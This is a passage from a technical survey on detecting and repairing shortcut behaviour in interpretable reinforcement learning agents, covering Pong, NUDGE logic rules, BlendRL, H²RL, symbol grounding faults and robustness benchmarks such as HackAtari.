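Checking the reward after each edit is a good habit for hand repairs too, but a designer who checks only on the training game could accept an edit that strengthens a shortcut and reject one that removes it but slightly lowers the score. Removing rarely visited nodes could also delete a branch that someone added for unusual situations. For a Pong repair, the designer would also want to run the same procedure on LazyEnemy.

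### Whether people find the edits easy

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to compare four Pong policies: an INTERPRETER program, a set of SCoBots rules, a NUDGE logic policy, and a set of polynomial equations from the INSIGHT system. The participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on whether they could tell how much each input mattered, whether they could follow how the policy used it, how much they trusted the policy, and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER scored highest on all four, and NUDGE was generally second.

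The study measured opinions about correcting a policy, but no participant edited one, so the ratings don't show whether people could find the fault in line 6, how long a repair would take, or whether the repaired program would work. The instructions also told participants that they only needed to understand the principle behind each policy, not read it carefully.

The comparison also favoured INTERPRETER because its program fitted into about 15 lines, while the SCoBots rules filled two long panels with dozens of numerical conditions. A SCoBot distilled into a small decision tree might have done much better. Most participants were probably also comfortable with Python, which not every user would be.

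The trust ratings are the hardest to interpret. The form showed the unedited INTERPRETER program, with the opponent's height still in line 6. Participants therefore gave the highest trust rating to a policy with a known shortcut. The form explained trust partly as being able to check that the policy acts for the right reasons, so some participants may have meant that they could have found a fault in the program, rather than that it had none.

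Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give the cost of human studies as one reason to look for other measures of interpretability. But at least one team has tested what happens when people edit trees. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) had 50 people play a cooperative cooking game with an AI teammate, with four rounds in each of two kitchens. Ten of them could edit the teammate's decision tree between rounds through a graphical interface, by adding or removing tests and changing the actions at the leaves. Each of the others had a teammate that retrained itself, a fixed tree they could see, a fixed tree they couldn't see, or a fixed neural network.

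In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who edited their teammate's decision tree improved significantly over the four rounds and did better than those with a fixed tree. Seeing the tree without being able to change it brought no measurable benefit. In the other kitchen, where players had to pass items to each other, editing produced no significant improvement, and the neural teammate did significantly better than every kind of tree. Even so, some people who edited the tree beat the best score achieved with the neural teammate there in the later rounds.

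The trees were very small, starting with two or three leaves and limited by the interface to 16. Even so, ratings of the interface's usability averaged 58 with a spread of 28, and people who already knew decision trees improved more in the optional kitchen. The participants were adapting a teammate to their own style of play, which is a different task from finding a hidden shortcut. The study shows that some people can improve a policy by editing its tree, and that the results depend a good deal on the person and the task.

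### Language models as editors

Since 2025, several research teams have used language models to do the editing. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), a model revises Atari policies written in Python, using records of play and feedback in plain language. The resulting programs were competitive with deep reinforcement learning and needed much less training time. In *Code to Control* (2026), the model receives information about what its program did, what it scored and where it failed, and the prompt directs it to the moments just before a death.

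Some systems make small repairs instead of rewriting the whole program. In *HuGo* (2026), a model repairs programs for humanoid robots by proposing local changes, to keep the working parts intact. If a change doesn't improve the robot's success rate, the model sees the failed attempt and tries something else. The process stops after three failures in a row, because small changes can't always fix a program's logic. A person editing a tree faces the same limit, as the SYMPOL example shows. Researchers can also edit neural policies. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) changes a robot policy's weights directly, but nobody can read such a change the way they can read a line of code.

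These systems revise programs to improve their performance, but in ordinary Pong, replacing the opponent's height with the ball's would barely improve it. A language model may avoid the shortcut anyway because it has already learned how people play Pong. Researchers can also steer the model by how they structure the starting program. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) began its Pong experiments with a program built around functions for predicting the ball's path and controlling the paddle, so the intended cue was part of the design before the model made any edits.

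Another way to steer the model would be to include LazyEnemy scores in its feedback, so that a program that follows the opponent would score badly. But LazyEnemy would then be part of the training, and a good score on it would no longer be independent evidence of a repair. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) separates feedback from final evaluation by withholding the final results from the coding agent that writes and revises the policy. For Pong, this would mean reserving a game variant for the final test that the editor, whether a model or a person, has never seen.

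## Editing the rules of a logic policy

A logic policy uses all its rules in every decision, unlike a decision tree, which uses only the branch a state follows. Changing one rule can therefore shift the probabilities of all the actions. This effect is easiest to see in NUDGE, which expresses a policy as weighted if-then rules.

### From a list of objects to a move

NUDGE first turns the list of objects into facts, each with a probability. Delfosse and colleagues give this example from GetOut, the game with a key, a door and an enemy:

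```
0.8   object 1 is the agent
0.6   object 2 is an enemy
0.3   object 1 is close to object 2
0.0   the agent should jump
```

The last fact starts at zero because only a rule can raise it. The jump rule requires that one object is the agent, another is an enemy, and the two are close. NUDGE tries every way of matching objects to these conditions. The match above gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.144, and multiplying by the rule's weight of 0.574 gives about 0.08. If there are several enemies, a smoothed maximum keeps roughly the highest result, so the same rule works regardless of the number of enemies.

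After applying all its rules, NUDGE has a value v for each action, usually between 0 and 1. The softmax then gives action a the probability

P(a) = exp(v_a) / Σ exp(v_b), summed over all actions b

The weights are easy to misread because the printed rules don't account for all of them. NUDGE gives a policy a fixed number of slots, and each slot divides a total weight of 1 among all the candidate rules. In GetOut there were five slots and ten candidates, so the slot that gave the jump rule 0.574 spread the other 0.426 over the remaining nine. NUDGE can drop low-weight rules after training, but until it does, someone who searches only the printed rules for a suspicious cue could miss part of the policy.

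### What each edit does to the probabilities

An editor can change a rule's conditions, its weight or the definition of a predicate, or delete the rule altogether. Suppose the agent has no key, the key is to its right, and an enemy is just behind it on the left, at a distance that counts as close with probability 0.9. The jump rule then gives "jump" a value of 0.52. A second learned rule, with a weight of 0.291, sends the agent right towards the key. No rule recommends going left. Leaving out the idle action and the unprinted rules, the edits have these effects:

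| Edit to the jump rule | Value of "jump" | Jump | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Lower the weight to 0.2 | 0.18 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Redefine "close" so that this distance counts as 0.2 | 0.11 | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| Add the condition "the enemy is to the right", here 0.1 true | 0.05 | 31% | 39% | 29% |
| Delete the rule | 0 | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Each edit makes "right" the most likely move, but even deletion leaves a 30% chance of jumping, because an action with a value of 0 still contributes exp(0) = 1 to the softmax. With values between 0 and 1, no action can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. Any of these edits is enough to change the agent's move if it always takes its most probable action. If it samples its actions from the probabilities instead, the edits only make jumping less frequent, and a designer would have to remove jumping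 from the list of actions to rule it out.

Adding a condition to a rule affects only that rule, while redefining "close" affects every rule that uses the word. In GetOut, only the jump rule uses it, but in Loot, where the agent matches keys to chests, all eight printed rules do.

Changing many weights by hand is risky. When Delfosse and colleagues kept the rules of trained agents but set every weight to 1, the average score in Loot fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play.

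Editors should also read a rule's conditions rather than rely on its name, since people added the names for clarity. In the printed policy for 3Fishes (called Threefish in the EXPIL experiments), the rules named "down to dodge" and "up to eat" have the same conditions: the other fish is bigger than the agent and on its left. Moving up or down may be a sensible way to avoid a big fish, but the second rule has nothing to do with eating.

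### One predicate swapped by hand

Delfosse and colleagues tested trained NUDGE agents on altered versions of three games, without retraining them.

| Altered game | What changed | Edit to the rules | Random | Neural PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes-C | Colour, not size, decides which fish to eat | One predicate swapped | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| GetOut+ | Larger level with five enemies | None | −22.5 | −20.9 | 3.6 |
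| Loot-C | Different chest colours | None | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |

The edit for 3Fishes-C replaced "is bigger than" with "has the same colour as" in the NUDGE rules. This is the only hand edit in the three tests, and it worked without any further training. However, it adapted the policy to a new task rather than fixing a fault in it. Judging fish by size was correct in the original game, and no unedited agent could be expected to know that the rule had changed. The neural agent's low score therefore shows only that people can't easily edit a network. There is also no score for the unedited NUDGE rules on 3Fishes-C, so the benefit of the edit is unknown. The altered game is somewhat easier too, because a small red fish is easier to dodge than a big one.

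The other two results concern robustness. In Loot-C, the NUDGE agents scored almost as well as in the original game, while the neural agents did little better than random. In GetOut+, NUDGE scored lower than in the original game and its scores varied widely (a spread of 2.9), but the neural agents had almost no success.

None of the tests involved a shortcut that someone had discovered in the rules. In Pong, repairing such a shortcut would mean changing "move up, if the opponent is above the agent" to "move up, if the ball is above the agent". This edit is as simple as the one in 3Fishes-C, but nobody has published the result of trying it. In the survey of how easily people thought they could correct a policy, NUDGE generally ranked second, behind INTERPRETER.

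### How the search for rules can copy a shortcut

NUDGE's search for rules that agree with a neural policy starts from a very general rule for each action, such as "jump, if there is an agent and an enemy". NUDGE gives each longer version R the score

score(R) = (1/N) · Σ π_neural(s) · π_R(s), summed over recorded states s

Here π_R(s) is the list of action probabilities when R is the only rule, and π_neural(s) is the neural policy's list. Their dot product is high when both favour the same action. N measures how often the rule's conditions hold, and dividing by it stops very general rules from scoring highly just because they apply everywhere. NUDGE keeps the k best rules, adds another condition to each, and repeats. It learns the weights from reward only after this search.

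The score measures agreement with the network, so if the network relies on a shortcut, rules that express the shortcut score well. For example, 1,000 recorded Pong states might include 980 in which both the ball and the opponent are above the agent's paddle, 10 in which only the opponent is, and 10 in which only the ball is. A network that follows the opponent might move up with probability 0.9 when the opponent is above the paddle and 0.1 otherwise. Its average probability of moving up would be 0.900 in the states where the rule "up, if the opponent is above" applies, and 0.892 in those where "up, if the ball is above" applies. Each rule applies in 990 states, so the shortcut rule scores slightly higher.

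If NUDGE keeps only one rule per action, it discards the intended rule before the agent has earned any reward. If it keeps several, it may keep both the intended rule and the shortcut, but their weights depend on reward, and both rules yield nearly the same reward in ordinary Pong.

Searching without the network's guidance would avoid the problem but usually gives worse policies. In the NUDGE experiments, an unguided version with 30 rules did worse in 3Fishes than a guided one with six, and an unguided version with 40 rules did worse in Loot than a guided one with eight. People can also write the candidate rules themselves, as an expert did for NUDGE's agents in the Atari games Asterix and Freeway. They also have to declare in advance which predicates and types of object the rules may use. Leaving the opponent out of that declaration would be equivalent to deleting a concept from a SCoBot,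 because the rules could not express the shortcut, whatever the network does.

### BlendRL and the part that rules don't cover

Logic rules work well for finding a route but poorly for precise reactions such as lining up a shot. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore combine a logic policy with a neural one that receives the screen's pixels:

final policy = β · neural policy + (1 − β) · logic policy

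The number β lies between 0 and 1 and changes from moment to moment. In the main version, readable rules set it. A trained Kangaroo agent had these:

```
0.78   use the neural policy, if a monkey is close
0.51   use the neural policy, if a coconut is close
0.11   use the logic policy, if nothing is around
```

The logic policy has rules for walking to a ladder and climbing it. People described the rules in plain language, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into logic and wrote a function for each predicate. Training then adjusts the network together with the weights of the action rules and blending rules.

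An edit to the logic policy reaches the agent's behaviour only in proportion to 1 − β. Imagine a BlendRL agent for Pong whose logic and neural parts both follow the opponent. Someone edits the rules to follow the ball. When the ball is below the paddle and the opponent above it, the edited logic policy moves down with probability 0.9, but the network still moves down with probability 0.1. If β is 0.8, the agent moves down with probability

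0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

and usually goes the wrong way. Anyone reading the action rules would think that the repair had worked.

An editor can at least see from the blending rules when the network is in control. In Kangaroo, this happens when monkeys are near, which is also when punching earns points. BlendRL can produce importance maps for the network's decisions, but these can miss a shortcut, as the maps of Pong agents did.

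An editor could change the blending rules to switch the network off, at a high price. Shindo and colleagues deliberately left punching, shooting and jumping over barrels out of the instructions for the rules, to see whether the network would learn them. They also trained NUDGE agents with the same rules and no neural part, which gives some idea of what the network contributes:

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
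|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE, same rules | 3,058 | 64 | 122 |
| BlendRL | 12,619 | 4,204 | 3,541 |

Retraining after an edit does not guarantee that the shortcut is gone either. The training objective includes a bonus for keeping β away from 0 and 1, which discourages phasing out the network, and the network continues to learn from the same reward. To remove a shortcut from both the network and the rules, a designer would need to remove the cue from the pixels as well as from the rules, or train the agent in a game where the cue is useless.

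BlendRL agents coped with some changes to their games without any edits to their rules. Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong, and moved Kangaroo's ladders. Neural PPO agents scored 0 in all three games, while BlendRL agents averaged 187 in Kangaroo, 113 in Seaquest and 263 in Donkey Kong. These returns appear to be on a smaller scale than the game scores above, since BlendRL agents averaged 186 in Kangaroo in another of the paper's experiments. With no enemies nearby, the blending rules favour the logic policy, so the test shows that the navigation rules work but reveals little about what the network has learned.

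### H²RL: using rules to train a network

*Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) presents Hybrid Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (H²RL), which uses rules to steer a network during training and then discards them. The method is aimed at games such as Kangaroo, where easy points lead agents away from the goal.

The team first trains a separate network for each of several skills, which they call options. In Kangaroo these include climbing, dealing with enemies and avoiding coconuts. Each skill has its own reward and its own modified version of the game. For climbing, the agent gets 20 points for reaching certain positions, in a game without coconuts. The rest of the training has two stages:

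1. A logic policy, the "manager", chooses a skill according to rules such as "get air, if oxygen is low, the agent has at least one diver and no enemy is overhead". A gate mixes the chosen skill's action probabilities with those of a new network, much as β does in BlendRL. The new network learns from the game's reward while the manager helps to steer.
2. The team removes the manager, the skills and the gate, and the network continues training by itself in the ordinary way.

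The manager probably helps because it takes the agent to places that the network would rarely reach alone, where the network can discover that climbing also earns points. These are the average scores, with their spreads:

| Agent | Seaquest | Kangaroo | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,247 ± 881 | 14,592 ± 491 | 4,536 ± 296 |
| Manager and network together | 2,812 ± 1,477 | 5,148 ± 3,950 | 33,690 ± 14,565 |
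| Network alone after stage 1 | 1,802 ± 400 | 2,754 ± 2,626 | 87,780 ± 32,786 |
| Network alone after stage 2 | 4,759 ± 1,004 | 131,842 ± 1,221 | 216,793 ± 125,655 |

Kangaroo and Donkey Kong restarted at the first level each time the agent finished it, so an agent that could complete that level could keep collecting points. In Seaquest, the gain over PPO was modest, and after the first stage the network still scored well below PPO.

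The success rates in Kangaroo are more informative than the scores. PPO agents averaged more than 14,000 points but never reached the second floor. The combined manager and network scored about a third as much, but reached the second floor in every run and the fourth in 50% of runs. Ye and colleagues also pretrained C51, a relative of DQN, on play recorded from the manager. The pretrained agent reached the fourth floor in every run but scored 8,193, compared with 13,854 for ordinary C51, which never left the bottom floor. Ranking by points alone would have placed the agents that ignored the joey above those that climbed. The team doesn't report floors for the network after stage 2, but it is hard to see how it could have scored nine times as much as PPO without climbing.

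An ablation tested which parts of the first stage matter:

| Version | Average Kangaroo score | Reached the third floor |
|---|---|---|
| PPO from pixels | 14,592 | 0% |
| PPO from pixels and the object list | 14,247 | 0% |
| Same skills, neural manager | 10,601 | 0% |
| Logic manager without the new network | 2,238 | 30% |
| Logic manager with the new network | 5,351 | 60% |

Giving the network readable object positions did not make it climb, and neither did giving it the skills without the rules. This is consistent with a fault in the reward. The ablation doesn't include a PPO agent trained for as long as the skills and both stages combined, so extra training may explain part of the final scores.

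Scores from different papers are not comparable here. When Ye and colleagues ran BlendRL, it averaged 1,482 in Kangaroo and 117 in Seaquest, far below the scores in the BlendRL paper. But their PPO agents scored over 18 times as much in Kangaroo as those in the BlendRL comparison.

The final H²RL agent plays from pixels alone, so it is faster and does not need to detect objects during play, but it is no longer readable. The rules describe how the manager played, and the network may no longer follow them after training on the game's misleading reward. If it has picked up a new shortcut, a designer has no rule to edit and would have to change the manager and repeat the training. Ye and colleagues also warn that badly designed rules could leave the network with rigid habits that are hard to override with further training. A tree distilled from the final network would show some of these problems,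 though only approximately.

### When a symbol means the wrong thing

Editing a rule has the intended effect only if the rule's symbols refer to the right things on the screen. That is a safe assumption for the agents above, which mostly get their objects from the game or from OCAtari. It is less safe when a network has to learn from pixels what "ball" or "ladder" means.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review a fault called a reasoning shortcut, in which a model follows its rules and gives correct answers while attaching the wrong meanings to its symbols. Their main example is a car with the rule

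stop, if there is a pedestrian or a red light

A network extracts "pedestrian" and "red light" from the camera image, and training corrects it only when the car stops or goes wrongly. If the network outputs "red light" whenever it detects a pedestrian, the car still stops every time it should. More data does not help, even if it covers every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the correct and incorrect outputs lead to the same decisions. Whenever a rule gives the same answer for two different sets of symbols, the correct answer is not enough to determine which set the network should have output.

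The fault can appear when someone edits the rule. Suppose the car becomes an ambulance, and the editor adds that it may pass a red light in an emergency. The new rule is sensible, but the ambulance now drives at pedestrians because its "red light" symbol also includes them.

Something similar could happen in Pong if a network that learns its symbols from reward attached "ball" to the opponent's paddle, since the two are nearly always at the same height. The rule "move up, if the ball is above the agent" would look as the designer intended, but the agent would still follow the opponent and fail on LazyEnemy. An editor can fix the original Pong shortcut because its symbols were accurate and only the rule was bad, but no rewording would help here because the rule is already right. GRAIL's "left of the ladder", which sometimes became true near a ladder on another platform, is a milder case from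 an actual game.

Marconato and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning task in which the agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem in either order and then a door, while avoiding lava. Because the order doesn't matter, a network can swap the meanings of "pickaxe" and "gem" without changing the agent's reward. Earlier research they review found that tasks of this kind allow an extremely large number of such misreadings. With a single task, however, the misreadings did not harm learning, because the agent still distinguished every object that mattered and only had the wrong names for some of them.

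Such renamings are harmless only while the task stays the same, and editing a rule changes the task. If someone rewrites the rule as "first the gem, then the pickaxe", the agent with swapped names will fetch the pickaxe first. Even before the edit, the swapped names will mislead anyone who reads the rules to find out what the agent is doing.

Renaming the symbols afterwards can fix a simple swap, but not a symbol that has merged two things, such as a "red light" that also covers pedestrians, because the information needed to separate them is gone. Marconato and colleagues add that learning the rules along with the symbols makes the problem worse, since a wrong rule and a wrong symbol can cancel each other out. Even labelled examples of each symbol may then not be enough to recover the right rule.

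The most direct way to check the symbols before editing a rule is still to compare the network's output with labels of what is on the screen. This is especially useful in states where two likely meanings of a symbol differ, such as LazyEnemy frames in which the ball and the opponent are far apart. In Atari games, OCAtari can label thousands of frames with little effort. In most other settings, people would have to do the labeling by hand.

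## Testing how much performance and robustness a repair restores

A repaired policy can read as intended and still play badly, so researchers also have to measure how it plays. Each team that published a repair tested it differently. For example, Delfosse and colleagues described how their guided Pong agent played on NoEnemy, while Kohler and colleagues ran their edited Pong program on LazyEnemy. To compare such repairs, researchers would need to run the same tests on all of them and use a common measure of success.

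### Which games to test on

A full test scores both the original agent and the repaired one on three kinds of game:

1. the training game, to see whether the repair cost any skill
2. the variant that exposed the shortcut
3. variants that the editor never used while making the repair

For the Pong shortcut, the second is LazyEnemy. The third should change something the repaired agent still uses, such as the speed of the ball in Pong or the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. Training a fresh agent on each variant, or letting people try it, is also a useful check that the variants aren't simply harder.

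If no variants were set aside for testing, an editor who kept adjusting a program until its LazyEnemy score rose might introduce a new shortcut, such as waiting wherever a motionless opponent's shots tend to arrive.

If the repair involves retraining, both agents need several training runs of the same length. A useful control is a third agent retrained in the same way, but with an irrelevant concept deleted instead of the shortcut. If it improves as much as the repaired agent, deleting the shortcut did not cause the improvement.

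Extra training runs are usually worth more than extra episodes. Suppose the average scores of different runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the episodes within a run have one of 4. With k runs of n episodes each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(5²/k + 4²/(k·n))

With three runs of 20 episodes, as in the SCoBots experiments, the error is 2.9 points. It stays at 2.9 with 200 episodes per run but falls to 1.6 with ten runs of 20 episodes.

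Editing a program by hand requires no retraining, so a designer can compare the same program before and after the edit. The result applies only to that program. To test whether the edit works on others, the designer could extract programs from several separately trained oracles and make the same edit to each.

### Recovery and cost

The studies of these repairs don't share a measure of how far a repair goes. A simple one, offered here as a working yardstick and not an established metric, divides the repaired agent's gain on the variant by the original agent's loss there:

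recovery = (repaired on variant − original on variant) / (original on training game − original on variant)

At 0%, the repair made no difference on the variant. At 100%, the repaired agent scores as well there as the original did on the training game. The cost on the training game should always appear beside it:

cost = original on training game − repaired on training game

The PPO agent scored 16.0 on Pong and −12.6 on LazyEnemy, a loss of 28.6 points. If a repaired version scored 15.0 on Pong and 10.3 on LazyEnemy, it would regain 22.9 of those points, a recovery of 80%, but lose 1 point on Pong.

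Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, use a related measure, the share of its own score that an agent retains on a variant:

retained = (variant score − lowest possible score) / (training-game score − lowest possible score)

The lowest possible score in Pong is −21. Here are both measures for the original agent, the imagined repair, and an imagined agent that plays badly everywhere:

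| Agent | Pong | LazyEnemy | Retained | Recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0 | −12.6 | 23% | – | – |
| Imagined repair | 15.0 | 10.3 | 87% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Imagined bad agent | −15.0 | −15.0 | 100% | −8% | 31.0 |

The bad agent retains its whole score because that score was already so low. Retained performance works well for comparing agents that all play the original game competently, but a repaired agent has to be compared with the agent before the repair.

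Recovery has weaknesses of its own. If the original agent lost only a point or two on the variant, dividing by that loss turns small random differences into huge percentages. If the variant is harder for every agent, even a perfect repair may fall short of 100%. Recovery can also exceed 100%. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1 on it, which would count as 107%, though for them the test game was also the training game. When the fault lies in the reward, points are the wrong measure. For Seaquest or Kangaroo, a better measure is the share of episodes in which the agent rescues the divers or reaches the joey.

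### Six input formats and the Pong shortcut

Changing an agent's input can make it more robust even if nobody edits its policy. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong with six kinds of input, then tested them on LazyEnemy and on a version with the opponent hidden. Four of the inputs are masks, images that keep the objects and remove the background.

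| Input | What the agent receives | Pong | LazyEnemy, with interval | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Greyscale frames | 21 | −4.4 (−11 to 0) | none reported |
| Object masks | Frames with the background blacked out | 21 | 20.0 (20 to 20) | 21 |
| Binary masks | Plain white boxes where the objects are | 21 | 11.3 (−2 to 20) | 21 |
| Class masks | Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 (3 to 14) | 21 |
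| Planes | A separate layer of boxes for each type | 21 | 12.4 (−1 to 20) | 21 |
| Object-property vector | A list of positions, sizes and other properties | 21 | −21.0 (−21 to −21) | −20.9 |

All six agents had a perfect score on the training game. On LazyEnemy, the agent with the most readable input, a vector of object properties, lost every point and did worse than the agent that played from raw pixels. SCoBots and decision trees start from the same kind of object-centric state. Readable input makes a repair possible because a person can delete the opponent's height. Until someone does, the network receives that height as a clean number that is as easy to use as the ball's, which can make the unrepaired agent more fragile.

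The masks still show the opponent, so the agents could have followed it. Blüml and colleagues attribute the difference to the convolutional network that processes the images, which first combines information from neighbouring parts of the screen. The ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, so the two are often close together, while the opponent is always on the far side. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the vector agent had a different kind of network and received two frames at a time instead of four.

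If we treat the switch from the vector to object masks as a repair, its recovery is 41/42, or 98%, with no loss of performance. Blüml and colleagues conclude that fixing the Pong shortcut does not require symbolic descriptions of the game. This holds for the score, but the resulting policy is a neural network that nobody can read or edit line by line. A designer could still delete an object by leaving it out of the mask.

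The scores in the table are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. This limits the influence of unusual episodes, but it can also hide a failed training run. Suppose two runs score 20 in each of ten episodes and a third, which still follows the opponent, scores −15 each time. The ordinary mean is 8.3, but the interquartile mean, which drops the seven best and seven worst of the 30 episodes, is 13.4. The wide intervals for binary masks and planes may mean that only some of those agents learned the shortcut, so anyone testing a repair should list each run separately.

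Results for the same kind of agent also vary between studies. PPO agents trained from pixels scored −12.6 on LazyEnemy in the first HackAtari experiments, −4.4 here and −15 in a later study. Differences in training set-up may explain part of this variation. A repair that appears to gain 8 points over another paper's score might therefore have gained nothing.

Masks also don't make agents robust in every game. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the masked agents' scores dropped sharply when the cars behaved differently. In River Raid, where a plane flies up a river, masking removes the river. The pixel agent's score fell by about 15% on a variant called Linear River, from 7,849 to 6,689, while the object-mask agent's fell by 63%, from 7,939 to 2,904. Presumably the masked agent had memorised the river's usual course because it couldn't see the banks.

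Derstroff and colleagues change the object list instead of the image. They choose one object as an anchor, usually the player, and subtract its position and velocity from those of every other object. A cauldron 5 pixels to the player's right then has the same coordinates wherever the player is on the screen, so the agent has to learn how to respond to it only once. Across 13 Atari games, with five training runs each, this raised the human-normalised score of one type of network from 54 to 110. On HackAtari variants the agents had never encountered, the loss in performance shrank from 30% to 4%.

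This is a large gain in robustness without any edit, and the subtractions are the same ones that single-feature trees lack. However, they don't remove the Pong shortcut, because with the agent's paddle as the anchor, the opponent's relative height is as easy to read as the ball's. An average over many games and variants can rise a lot while one shortcut survives, so a repair has to be scored on the variant that exposed the fault.

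### HackAtari: agents, people and unidentified SCoBots

A 2025 HackAtari study shows how often agents fail when a game changes slightly. It compared 12 kinds of agent on 17 games, each with one to four variants. Six kinds, including DQN and PPO, played from pixels. Of the other six, which received object-based inputs, four used the masks described above, one used the object-property vector, and one was SCoBots. Most variants simplify the game or change something that shouldn't matter, such as a colour. None of the agents trained on the variants, and each score covers 30 episodes.

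The researchers measured the change in each agent's score above random play:

change = (variant score above random − original score above random) / original score above random

A result of −100% means that the agent plays no better than random. PPO agents' scores fell from 18 on ordinary Pong to −15 on LazyEnemy. If random play scores −20.7 on both versions, the change is (5.7 − 38.7)/38.7, or −85%. Three of the other pixel agents dropped by similar amounts. Another, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, so an agent trained from pixels doesn't always depend as heavily on the opponent, though IMPALA had never mastered ordinary Pong.

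People played one variant of each of 15 games. To limit the effect of any one erratic session, the researchers took the interquartile mean of each person's episodes and then averaged across people. Unlike the agents, people did not systematically get worse on the easier variants, so the agents' losses are hard to attribute to the variants' difficulty. In Kangaroo, for instance, PPO agents fell from 13,525 points to 0 in the variant without dangers.

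SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of the object-based agents, 20%, and lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. The researchers say they received the SCoBots already trained from the developers, but they don't state whether these agents were guided or unguided. The results therefore don't show that repairing concepts makes agents robust.

The scores don't settle the question. In Boxing, the SCoBots in this study averaged 51, compared with 97.1 for unguided agents and 69.0 for guided ones in the original experiments. In Asterix, they averaged 883, compared with more than 5,000 for both kinds in the original experiments. The published results also list the same score and interval for the SCoBots in Bowling as in Boxing, which looks like a copying error. The 20% figure therefore isn't evidence for deletion or any other repair. To measure the effect of guidance, someone would have to run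 guided and unguided SCoBots on the same variants.

A percentage drop also flatters agents that had little skill to begin with, as these results show:

| Game and change | PPO from pixels | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar: the player looks like a paint roller | 1,052 → 271 | 116 → 116 |
| Amidar: the enemies look like pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 116 → 18 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 21 → 21 |
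| Bank Heist: there are two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 720 → 108 |
| Fishing Derby: the fish start on different sides | 41 → −98 | 23 → −4 |

In the first row, PPO lost 781 points and SCoBots lost none, but PPO still scored more than twice as much as SCoBots on the variant. The Breakout result is more convincing because an agent that receives positions and no colours should not be affected by red paint, although a score of 21 is still low.

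The object-based agents coped best with changes in appearance, but all of them failed many of the changes to gameplay. When the two boxers in Boxing swapped sides, the object-mask agent's score fell from 94 to −53 and the object-property agent's from 87 to −35, while SCoBots scored 63. A designer who tests a repair only with new colours would miss most of the remaining faults. The object-mask agents in this study trained for only 40 million frames, compared with 200 million for the PPO agents, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

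### When matching the right mix of actions misleads

Judging a repaired agent by how closely its behaviour resembles a trusted policy's can be misleading, because an agent can match the policy's overall mix of actions and still play badly. Suppose a good Pong agent moves up half the time and down half the time. An agent that makes the opposite move in every state has the same mix of actions but loses every rally.

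Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, found a subtler form of this problem in a hotel-pricing simulator. The policy is an editable table whose 9,000 cells each set the target price for one combination of time, rooms left and market conditions. Every cell starts with the same value. An editor tries to bring the table closer to a benchmark policy by raising, lowering or setting the prices in rectangular blocks of cells. The editor receives only summaries for 12 regions of the table, such as a report that the current policy charges high prices too often in one of them, and can't look up the benchmark's price in any particular state.

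The simplest comparison is the distance between the two policies' overall action frequencies:

D₁ = Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, summed over all actions a

Here p(a) is the share of decisions in which the edited policy takes action a, and q(a) is the benchmark's share. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical for every action and 2 if the two have no actions in common.

Zhu and Chang compared a language model with a search algorithm that had no information about what the actions meant. The search algorithm came closer to the benchmark's overall mix of actions, with a distance of 0.214 against the language model's 0.266. It also did better on a stricter measure, which compares the action mix region by region on states the benchmark visits (0.328 against 1.197). But its revenue per available room was only 98.91, compared with 108.47 for the language model and 108.75 for the benchmark. An edited policy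 changes which states come up later, so resembling the benchmark on the benchmark's own states doesn't guarantee good results.

The search algorithm tried only 500 candidate tables and the language model tried 2,500, so this comparison of the two editors isn't fair. The mismatch between resemblance and revenue doesn't depend on which editor is better. For a game-playing agent, a high rate of agreement with the oracle or a human player therefore can't replace a score from actual play.

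The rest of the test is a good model for testing repairs to readable policies. The editor, a language model, never received information about revenue and couldn't change the simulator or the metrics. Zhu and Chang chose the final tables using separate episodes, then ran each chosen table once on the same 5,000 held-out episodes. They also tried scrambling the regions in the feedback, so that it looked normal but no longer described the right parts of the table. Revenue fell to 94.30, so the editor had evidently been using the content of the feedback and not just benefiting from many attempts.

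Converting the summaries into prices without any language model earned 107.90, so a very simple method achieved most of the revenue gain. The equivalent comparison in Pong would be between an elaborate automatic repair and replacing one variable by hand. The hotel experiment also involved no known shortcut, so it tests the evaluation method more than the kind of repair that the Pong agents needed.

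### Robot policies edited by language models

Two other studies from 2026 tested edits on robot policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Language models changed the networks' weights directly, without training them further. Because these networks are not readable, the success rates don't carry over to edits of trees or rules, but the studies have better controls than most tests of readable policies.

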